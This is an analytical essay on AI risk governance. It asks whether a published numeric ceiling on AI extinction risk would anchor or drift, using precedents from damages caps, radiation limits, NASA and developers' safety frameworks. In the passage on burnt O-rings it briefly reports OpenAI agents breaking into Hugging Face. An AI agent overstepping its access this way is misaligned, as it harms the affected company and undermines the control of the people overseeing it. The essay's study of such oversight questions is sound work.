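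Robbennolt and Studebaker (1999), in *Anchoring in the Courtroom*, varied the cap on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Participants read about a personal injury case and awarded both compensation and punitive damages. The caps were $100,000, $5 million and $50 million. Greene, Coon and Bornstein (2001), in *The Effects of Limiting Punitive Damage Awards*, explain that these were the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of punitive awards in a pilot test. Punitive awards rose with the cap, and a high cap produced larger awards than no cap. Compensation also rose with the cap, although the cap didn't apply to it. A second experiment replicated the effect. If limits on AI risk work in the same way, a loose ceiling on extinction risk could also lead officials to set looser limits for lesser disasters.

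In a later dissertation, Apostal (2006) gave students a case about a patient who caught HIV from a company's blood supply. Students with a $5 million cap on punitive damages awarded more than students with no cap, and the awards shrank as the cap fell to $300,000 and then $50,000.

A figure in the law can influence judges too. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked American magistrate judges what to award a badly injured plaintiff. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for this kind of lawsuit in a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, but the low figure still pulled down their awards, which averaged $882,000, against $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw the motion.

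In the experiments on caps, a cap far above the awards people would make without it pulls awards up, while a cap near or below that level holds them down. This supports the objector's fear about loose ceilings but counts against it for strict ones.

The experiments had mixed results on whether a cap narrows the range of numbers. In Apostal's dissertation, caps at every level made awards less variable. Awards for the broken wrist became more variable with the cap, as did punitive awards under Robbennolt and Studebaker's high cap. A published ceiling might therefore shift the numbers under debate without narrowing their range.

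Real damages caps have mostly done what legislators wanted. Sharkey cites a RAND study of 257 malpractice verdicts in California, where the state's $250,000 cap reduced the final judgments by 30%. But judges made those cuts after the verdict, and most states forbid anyone to tell the jury about the cap. Those legislatures probably feared that jurors would treat the maximum as a suggestion. The California verdicts give some support to that fear. Of the nonzero awards for pain and suffering, 10.5% were exactly $250,000, compared with 1.9% at $200,000 and 3.3% at $300,000. The cap may have led some of these jurors to award less and others to award more, and the totals don't show how many did each.

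No one can keep the people who set AI limits from hearing about earlier limits, so the remedy that most states use for juries isn't available.

### Credit-card rates that settled at the limit

A legal price cap can sometimes help sellers keep prices high when the law forbids them to agree on a price. In the 1980s many American states capped credit card interest rates. If a state's cap was 18% and competition would have brought rates down to 15%, every bank could charge 18% and expect the others to choose the same obvious number, which economists call a focal point.

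Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, used a statistical model to separate banks whose rates were held down by the ceiling from banks that could have charged less but chose to match it. They concluded that tacit collusion at ceilings that were not holding rates down was common in the early 1980s. In their 2001 working paper, they report that well over half of the card issuers in the sample charged exactly their state's maximum. Matching was more common where a few issuers dominated the market and less common where the ceiling was high. By the end of the decade, the market had become national and the collusion was harder to sustain.

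Other evidence is mixed. Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of petrol prices in eight Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007, which found that price-cap laws were associated with higher prices. The researchers lacked the firm-level data needed to confirm collusion. *Collusion through price ceilings?* reports on laboratory markets designed to make a focal point as likely as possible. Participants colluded no more often with a ceiling than without one.

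Unlike anchors, focal points need no error of judgment, and the banks knew what they were doing. Governments that set AI limits could behave the same way if each worries that a stricter rule than its neighbours' will drive developers abroad. Once one country publishes 1 in 10,000 a year, that becomes the obvious figure for the rest to match, including some that would have preferred 1 in a million. Without a published figure, though, the same worry would still exist and might lead to no limits at all. A strict first figure could also be the one that everybody matches, as long as the countries where developers might go adopt it too.

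### Three in a million

The best-known ceiling on extinction risk comes from the making of the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen and start a reaction that might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. In March 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance that the explosion would vaporize the earth had been above about three in a million. Calculation put the chance slightly lower, and the work went on.

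There is good reason to doubt this. Buck was paraphrasing a conversation about events some seventeen years earlier, and Compton had told the story differently in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). He recalled deciding that nobody should ever make the bombs unless the physicists could show firmly that they could not explode the air or the sea, a standard that includes no number. In their 1946 technical report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. They found that the losses would exceed the gains, and they gave no probability. After another writer revived Buck's version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, insisted there in 1976 that the calculations had shown the catastrophe to be impossible.

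Even if Buck reported Compton accurately, an estimate just under the limit deserves suspicion. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction would also have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths from a single test.

The precedent became relevant again around 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle collider. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists used astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays, to set upper limits on the danger. One group calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million, far below Compton's supposed limit, and found this reassuring.

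The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He pointed out that with six billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million still allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with how governments already control radiation hazards, the chance of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in a thousand trillion a year, even if future generations are given no weight. Compton's figure, taken as an annual risk, is three billion times higher.

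Kent doesn't fit the anchoring claim well. A figure of three in a million had been in print for 45 years, but he arrived at a very different one because he started from radiation policy and calculated his own. However, his conclusion never became the common reference point, and writers on AI still refer to the bomb test far more often than to Kent. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum post, describes the test and the first particle accelerator as gambles its readers may have been willing to accept, and warns that people who accept one such gamble will be talked into the next.

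In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark put his own estimate at about 90%. He hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for common safety rules. Buck's story includes both a risk estimate and a ceiling, but Tegmark's proposal includes only the estimate, so a company could publish a Compton constant of 30% without saying at what probability it would stop. *The Guardian*'s report on the proposal gave Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's interview. Few readers are likely to have noticed, which suggests that people have often cited Compton's number without relying on its exact size.

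### The larger numbers in circulation

A new ceiling would enter a debate that already includes numbers. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over thirty years. Dario Amodei's 25% covers "extreme negative impacts", a broader category than extinction. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, called such estimates "just guessing" and said only that the risk was "not zero". None of these people proposed their figure as an acceptable risk.

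Economists and philosophers have come closer to doing so. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. His simplest example assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that it carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption.

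Each further year of AI raises people's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because until then the gain outweighs the risk. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. Its value rises as people grow richer, since extra goods matter less to them while staying alive lets them enjoy all that they have. When they should stop depends on how quickly that value rises. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, the value takes 40 years to climb from six to ten, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of about 33%. If extra goods lose their appeal faster, in a way that economists consider at least as realistic, people should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

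Jones presents his result as a way to think about the choice, and it is highly sensitive to one assumption about taste. It also changes if AI cures diseases, because the lives saved would considerably raise the risk worth running.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made many people take the danger seriously, reached a still larger number in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone will otherwise die of something. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that went well would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore lengthen the average life if the chance of catastrophe were below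 about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research that improves with time, and in many of them the best policy is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. A reader who counts future generations would reject the starting point, because extinction would eliminate those generations while a delay would do them very little harm.

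| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 97% | Bostrom | Highest chance of catastrophe at which building still lengthens the average life, in his simplest model |
| About 33%, or about 4% | Jones | Total extinction risk worth running for growth, under two assumptions about taste |
| 10 to 20% | Hinton | Estimated chance of extinction over thirty years |
| Three in a million | Attributed to Compton | Highest acceptable chance that one bomb test would end the world |
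| 1 in a thousand trillion a year | Kent | Limit consistent with radiation policy |

### Which way a strict ceiling would pull

A ceiling of one in a million a year is well below most of the figures the public has heard about AI. If anchors affect extinction limits roughly as they affect estimates of redwood height, publishing that ceiling should lower the limits people propose. Suppose a committee that had heard only Hubinger's estimate of 10% would settle on a limit of 1 in 1,000. Changing its anchor from 10% to one in a million would lower the anchor by five tenfold steps. With an anchoring index of 0.5, the committee's proposal would fall by two and a half steps, to about 1 in 300,000.

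This calculation assumes that an estimate of the risk pulls people's choice of limit toward it, which may be wrong. A person who believes the risk is 10% may be frightened into demanding a limit of one in a billion. The figures from Jones and Bostrom are more likely to pull limits up because, like a limit, they express how much risk is worth accepting. They have reached a much smaller audience than Hubinger's 10%, but that audience includes economists and officials who choose limits.

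Strict ceilings may also have less influence as anchors, for two reasons. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that anchors set too high moved people's estimates more than anchors set too low, perhaps partly because heights and distances can't go below zero, which leaves less room for low estimates. That limit disappears on a logarithmic scale. Other researchers have found that extreme anchors influence people less than moderate ones. If so, the figure of 1 in 70 billion trillion, which comes from extending the Dutch nuclear rule, might seem too strange to influence anyone, while one in a million, which officials know from other industries, could have more effect.

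Campbell notes in the *Iowa Law Review* that many defence lawyers are reluctant to answer a large demand with a low figure of their own, because jurors may take any figure as an admission that the defendant is liable. Opponents of extinction ceilings have a similar worry. Answering Jones's 4% with one in a million turns the discussion to how much extinction risk to accept, when some people taking part may have thought until then that no amount was acceptable.

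The first number can only raise the tolerance of someone who would have answered "none". An index on a logarithmic scale can't represent that answer, because zero has no logarithm. If a ceiling persuades such a person to accept one in a million, it has made them laxer, as the objector says.

The effect of anchoring on the eventual limit depends on how a committee combines its members' views. Suppose one member of a two-person panel would allow no risk, the other would allow 1 in 1,000, and they split the difference at 1 in 2,000. If a published ceiling of one in a million leads the first to accept that figure and the second to come down to 1 in 30,000, their average becomes about 1 in 58,000, nearly thirty times stricter. But on a five-member panel that decides by vote, with three members for a ban, the same ceiling could turn a ban into a permitted risk of one in a million. Anchoring therefore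 gives people who are close to winning a ban a strong reason to keep numbers out of the debate, though no government appears to be close to adopting one.

Because of anchoring, it also matters who publishes first. Even an unofficial or unserious figure can act as an anchor. If the first ceiling on extinction were as large as the 10% in Campos and colleagues' sample tolerance, or came from a company whose current models had to pass it, later committees would start from too high a number.

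## Whether limits rise once they are published

Publishing a strict ceiling first would achieve little if governments then kept raising it. The drift claim is that they will. Some industries have had numeric limits for ninety years, so the claim can be checked against their history.

A limit can drift in three ways. Suppose a regulator sets a ceiling of one in a million a year on the chance that AI causes extinction. The regulator could raise the limit, for example by replacing it with five in a million five years later. It could loosen the limit by keeping the figure but no longer counting models that companies use only internally, so that the same figure allows more risk. Or breaches could become routine while the figure and the rules stay the same, as when one company gets an exception for an estimate of 1.2 in a million, another gets one for 1.5 in a million, and after a few years exceptions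 no longer surprise anyone.

Raising a published limit is easier to notice than loosening or routinely breaching it, because someone has to publish the new figure. Loosening or routine breaches can make a limit worthless even if it has never been raised.

### Ninety years of radiation limits

The longest series of published limits is for workers' exposure to radiation. US regulators measure it in rem, a unit that weights a dose by the biological harm it does. Natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem a year. The international figures come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, and the committee that preceded it.

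| Year | International recommendation for workers | Rough equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day | 50 rem |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen a week | 15 rem |
| 1958 | An average of 5 rem a year over a career | 5 rem |
| 1977 | 5 rem in any one year | 5 rem |
| 1990 | An average of 2 rem a year over five years, and never more than 5 in one | 2 rem |

The radiation limit fell by a factor of 25 in 56 years, mostly because of growing concern about radiation's harms. In the 1950s geneticists worried about inherited damage as bomb tests and a growing nuclear industry exposed many more people. In the 1980s researchers recalculated the doses that survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had received, and concluded that radiation caused more cancer than they had thought.

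The second of these changes makes the record less reassuring than it looks in the table. In 1977 the ICRP put the chance of a fatal cancer at about 1.25% per 100 rem, so a worker who received the full 5 rem ran a risk of about 1 in 1,600 for each year at that dose. By 1990 it had raised the estimate for workers to 4% per 100 rem, so a worker at the new limit of 2 rem ran a risk of about 1 in 1,250 for each year. The permitted probability of death therefore rose by about a quarter, even though the permitted dose fell by 60%.

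When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its radiation rules in 1991, it kept its limit at 5 rem instead of following the ICRP down to 2 rem, citing its regulatory experience. Under the ICRP's newer estimate, that unchanged limit permits a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 500, more than three times the 1977 estimate for the same dose. Any limit on a stand-in for risk, such as a dose or a test score, can loosen in this way when the science changes. A limit on probability itself can't loosen for that reason, but it can if someone finds a more convenient way of estimating the probability.

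The American limit has not changed since then, despite pressure from both sides. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended preparing the case for a lower limit, and the commissioners refused. In 2015 the agency received three petitions that asked it, among other things, to double the limit to 10 rem, on the theory that small doses of radiation are good for people. It rejected them in 2021. An objector who thinks published limits drift upward has to explain why this one did not move for 35 years despite pressure from a rich industry. Anchoring is one possible explanation.

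### Keeping the limit and dropping the duty

However, for about fifty years the NRC also required plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a requirement similar to the British duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits" in its place. The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

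The NRC's July 2026 proposal would delete ALARA and leave the main dose limits unchanged. The chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that this lowered the standard. He asked people to imagine a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour and a further rule on top of it (Michigan Public, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026), but real roads do have a further rule, the duty to drive with care.

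The proposal does more than remove one phrase. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their employer took specified steps and they stayed under a cap covering several years. A licensee could obtain a variance from the public limit case by case. A five-year assessment would replace the report now required after an unplanned dose above an annual limit. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* adds that the agency wants to increase the dose limits for effluent, the radioactive material that plants release into air and water. The claim that the limits "are not changing" is therefore true of the figures most people would look up, but the proposal would raise some lesser-known limits and loosen how the well-known ones apply.

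The NRC's stated reasons have little to do with new science. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency considered fixed limits with nothing required below them, but concluded that the evidence does not support any line below which radiation is categorically safe. It kept the assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Its complaint was that ALARA gives inspectors and operators no clear stopping point, so some licensees spend far more to avoid a given dose than is justified under the NRC's own guidance. That is a fair criticism of a duty to keep improving. But when the agency heard the same complaint in 2021, it answered that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, a description it still calls correct. The changes since then are the executive order and a wish for more electricity. The proposal cites global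 competition in artificial intelligence as a reason for urgency.

In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates the measurable saving at about $9.5 million a year, a small sum for a whole industry, although it says it could not quantify some of the benefits. Nieh expects the larger effect to be on new reactors, whose designers would know exactly how much shielding to install.

Whether people will receive more radiation is in dispute. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that the rule would expose workers and the public to higher doses to save the industry money. The industry's chief nuclear officer, Doug True, said in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that plants would not "let everything run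 up to the limits". Plants also have a practical reason to keep doses down, since work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA at its own sites, so its workers' doses over the next few years may show who is right.

This matters for AI because the duty to keep reducing risk is the best answer to the charge that a limit endorses the risk below it. The American proposal shows that a government can remove that duty and keep the limit, and the risk below the limit is then accepted rather than tolerated. In 1991 the NRC aimed for radiation workers to run roughly the same risk of death from the job as workers in other industries. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year would face a far higher risk, 1 in 500 a year. The comparison held because most workers received much less than the limit, probably in part because of ALARA.

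The NRC had not finalized the change by late 2026. It stopped taking comments on 31 August, and a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027.

### Burnt O-rings

Most of the literature on routine breach goes back to the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints so that hot gas couldn't leak out. The designers did not intend the gas to touch the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of them. They studied the damage, decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. More rings came back damaged, and each time the engineers judged the damage against what they had already accepted. After bad damage in 1985, NASA formally restricted launches until the problem was resolved,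 then waived the restriction for flight after flight.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

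The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed procedure. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew to keep to a schedule. Each decision to accept a deviation had been reviewed and backed by analysis, and each became the baseline for judging the next. She called this process the normalization of deviance. People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard, without any single decision having to look reckless to the people making it.

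The O-ring design allowed no erosion, so the original limit was in effect zero. NASA introduced a number only later, to justify the erosion that had occurred. This is evidence against the view that an absolute prohibition is less likely to drift than a number. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described NASA's reasoning after one flight. Gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and tests showed that a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't meant to burn at all, so the burning was evidence that nobody understood the joint.

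NASA also came to accept foam loss from the shuttle's external fuel tank. The requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could strike the orbiter, but foam came off repeatedly and crews still came home safely. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more people died. The investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain the accident.

Both cases come from NASA and were studied because they ended in disaster. Nobody collects the cases in which engineers relaxed an unnecessarily strict standard and were right. Vaughan's account is still very plausible for an extinction ceiling. If a regulator approves a model whose estimated yearly risk is 1.5 in a million, against a ceiling of one in a million, the world will almost certainly survive the year. The regulator would learn almost nothing from this, whereas NASA's engineers could at least examine a scorched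 O-ring. But survival would feel like evidence that the higher risk was acceptable.

AI developers may get warnings of that sort from smaller failures. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI did not treat that breach as routine, but breaches would be routine if later escapes of the same seriousness led to shorter pauses, and then only to a paragraph in a report.

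### NASA's odds of losing a crew

NASA has also published explicit probabilities of killing astronauts, and they appear to show a limit rising. In 2004, after the loss of Columbia, the agency's Astronaut Office asked that the shuttle's replacement have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its crew during launch. A NASA study the next year estimated that the agency's preferred new rocket would carry half that risk. NASA cancelled that programme, and when it hired companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station instead, it required a chance of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270, which looks almost four times looser than the 2004 limit.

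The two figures cover different things, though. The 1 in 270 is for a whole mission, including up to 210 days in orbit, where debris can puncture a docked capsule. A mission with a risk of 1 in 1,000 at launch and the same on return can add another 1 in 590 from its months in orbit and still meet 1 in 270, so the launch limit need not have changed. Published limits can't show drift unless they cover the same thing, just as an hourly aviation limit can't be compared directly with a yearly nuclear one. The merger of the three US rocket-launch ceilings into one can also mislead, because it looks as if a limit more than tripled.

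NASA had reasons to avoid a figure that no vehicle could meet. After the last shuttle landed in 2011, it could send astronauts to the station only by buying seats on Russian capsules. So it is plausible that NASA relaxed its ambitions. But an Astronaut Office request is not a binding requirement, and the safest conclusion is that the series doesn't show a rise clearly enough to support the objection.

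The new limit was also lower than the risk of flying on the shuttle. NASA put the risk of losing the crew on a late shuttle flight at about 1 in 90, and two of the programme's 135 flights killed their crews. In 2020 it estimated the risk of the first crewed SpaceX flight at 1 in 276, just within the limit. An estimate that close may mean that people revised their assumptions until the flight passed. It could equally mean that engineers improved the design until it passed and then stopped, since they had no duty to reduce the risk further.

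### Promises with no number in them

AI companies' safety commitments are a rough comparison, because most contain no probability. In December 2025 METR counted Anthropic and OpenAI among eight developers whose policies set conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy at that time paired each capability threshold with safeguards meant to reduce risk "to acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable".

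In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The company argued, Prothom Alo reports, that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, the company's chief executive signed the petition asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, which at least fits the argument that pausing alone was the problem.

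The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than nothing, and having the provision does not mean OpenAI has used it. Still, the provision makes OpenAI's safety requirements depend on how careless other developers are.

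Neither company had a numeric limit, so publishing one can't be what loosened these commitments. Competition explains both cases better, and both companies cited it. The same pressure would act on a numeric limit. If a company had promised to keep the risk below one in a million, but reached two in a million while a rival was at a thousand in a million, it could make the same argument Anthropic did.

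Numeric limits might still do harm by speeding up a process that competition starts. Testing this would require comparing many numeric commitments with many verbal ones under similar pressure, and there are hardly any numeric ones in AI. The nearest example is xAI's pair of limits on test scores, a single case in which the company dropped the limits rather than gradually raising them.

The radiation record points the other way. Under an executive order hostile to both, the numeric dose limit survived but the duty to keep doses as low as "reasonably achievable" did not, partly because people could attack that phrase as vague. A regulator that had asked the public to tolerate 5 rem for decades would have found it much more awkward to announce 10 than to drop the duty. An objector could reply that the number made the duty easier to drop, because officials could truthfully say the limits had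 not changed. Both arguments seem partly right. A number is harder to change than a phrase, but it can also give cover for changes to the rules around it.

### Twenty releases at 10% each

Risk can also grow while every company keeps its promises, if those promises limit only the marginal risk from each new model. Suppose each model may add up to 10% to the total risk from the models already available. The first could raise the total from 1 to 1.1, and the second from 1.1 to 1.21. After 20 releases, the total could be about 6.7 times its starting level. Five developers releasing four models a year each could reach that level in one year.

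The growth is so fast because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If regulators instead fixed the baseline at the start and let each model add at most 10% of it, the total would grow linearly.

| Releases | Total risk if each adds 10% of the current total | Total risk if each adds 10% of the starting total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3 |
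| 50 | 117 | 6 |

Real releases need not use the whole allowance. Many add nothing that criminals could use, some replace a more dangerous model, and defences may improve. The table shows how much the rule would permit even if nobody broke it or raised a ceiling.

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models. They warn that when baselines shift, total risk can rise unnoticed while each company feels safe because it compares well with its peers. OpenAI's framework uses both fixed and shifting baselines. Its threshold for help with biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Its provision on rivals compares safeguards with whatever another developer has just released, so that baseline can change.

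Marginal rules don't have to let risk compound. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. The principle allows no increase in risk, so repeated use doesn't make risk compound. GAMAB would be hard to apply to AI, because a new model usually joins the old ones on the market, whereas a new railway signalling system replaces the old one.

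An absolute ceiling would stop the compounding in principle. Suppose the total risk starts at 0.5 in a million a year, the ceiling is one in a million, and every release adds the full 10%. The eighth release would be the first to exceed the ceiling, taking the total to 1.07 in a million, and the regulator would refuse it.

This works only if the ceiling covers all developers together and somebody estimates their total risk far more accurately than is now possible. If the best estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, 24 successive releases could each raise the total by 10% before the increase exceeded the uncertainty. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one would find all 24 increases acceptable.

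Even with perfect estimates, the eighth developer would have a grievance. Its model adds less than 0.1 in a million, the kind of increase regulators allowed seven times before, yet it alone has to stop. It would ask the regulator to withdraw another developer's model or raise the ceiling. Its customers and perhaps its government would prefer a higher ceiling, and so might the other seven developers, because they would all like to release another model. An absolute ceiling therefore concentrates the pressure to raise the limit at one moment, when those asking have a reasonable complaint. But an official would have to sign the increase and defend it in public, whereas under the marginal rule the total would pass one in a million with an ordinary release, without anyone deciding that it should.

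## The reply that silence normalizes risk just as much

Supporters of a published ceiling reply that companies go on building advanced AI without one, so the risk of extinction remains. A company that continues despite knowing of some chance of disaster accepts a level of risk whether or not it names one. If it doesn't name the level, it imposes that level on everybody without debate. Refusing to state a number therefore normalizes the risk at least as much as stating it would.

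People who disagree on most other things make parts of this argument. Koessler and colleagues use it to support risk thresholds, while Khlaaf and Myers West use it against the companies that want to set their own. After a meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) applied it to the whole industry, warning that scholars tend to look at one company's process at a time, while "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively".

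Society may be bearing the risk from AI without accepting it. A family living downwind of a chemical plant it has never heard of bears a risk in this way, unlike a passenger who reads about train crashes and boards anyway. Most people are closer to the family's situation, and many of those who do know about the danger from AI want development to slow.

Developers know about the risk and could stop, so "accept" describes them better, although on Kelman's reasoning they needn't have accepted any particular level. A company that has continued without deciding how much risk is too much is arguably worse than one that has secretly settled on a 3% limit, because the first might continue even if the true risk were 30%.

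The claim that development continues is accurate for now. Ghaffary reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed parts of its work and paused some internal training over safety concerns. She added that a wider slowdown would presumably require fierce rivals to coordinate in good faith.

### What twelve developers wrote down

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the topic, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. Two researchers at SaferAI split the initial scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. The median company scored 18% overall.

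Companies scored between 3% and 22% on setting a risk tolerance, with a median of 7%. Four fifths of the score depended on the tolerance itself, with equal weight on whether the company described it in words, whether it attached any probabilities, and whether it gave both severity and probability as numbers. The last fifth depended on how the company arrived at its tolerance.

| Developer | Setting a risk tolerance | Described in words | Some use of probabilities |
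|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 75% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere | 3% | 10% | 0% |

All twelve scored zero for giving severity and probability together as numbers, and even the 10% scores in the last column were given for very little. Meta got its 10% for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risk. Magic, a smaller developer, wrote of an attacker having "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before OpenAI would stop.

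The study's graders wanted companies to give numbers. Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both the study and the framework its criteria come from. Under the graders' weights, a company that described its tolerance perfectly in words and consulted the public about it, but withheld every probability on principle, could have scored no more than about 47%.

But no company came near 47%. If developers kept quiet because they thought a number would devalue human life, they would probably describe their limits carefully in words and ask outsiders about them. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. These scores are the best evidence that developers impose their tolerances without debate, and they suggest that most of the silence has little to do with respect for a taboo.

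Developers say least about loss of control, the route most relevant to extinction. xAI set a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind lists levels of ability at which a model might start to undermine human control, but does not "associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria" because, it says, they are exploratory. If one of its models reaches such a level, the company will still have to decide whether to release it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to scrutinize.

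A vague standard can also loosen without anyone being able to prove it. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of one dangerous capability. Version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This is a capability threshold rather than a risk tolerance, and the company may have had good reasons to drop the figure, but an outsider would now struggle to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

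Scores like these can depend on the grader. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) used the same headings and gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance, against 13% from Stelling and colleagues. Between the two assessments, xAI rewrote its framework and the criteria changed from "most" risks to "all", so the drop could come from the company, the graders or both. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the two sets of scores differ by at most two points.

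Both sets predate the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The Institute found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". The index used a different method, so its grades can't show whether developers have become clearer about the risk they accept.

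### "Acceptable" and "not zero"

Some people speak openly about the danger but give no figure. Paul Christiano speaks of an "acceptable level", and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind says "not zero". Ghaffary reports that Christiano also warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Basir, Ibrahim signed the 2023 statement that ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and she thinks it would be irresponsible to stop talking about existential risks.

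The estimate "not zero" is as true of a one-in-a-billion risk as of a nine-in-ten risk, so nobody could use it to decide anything.

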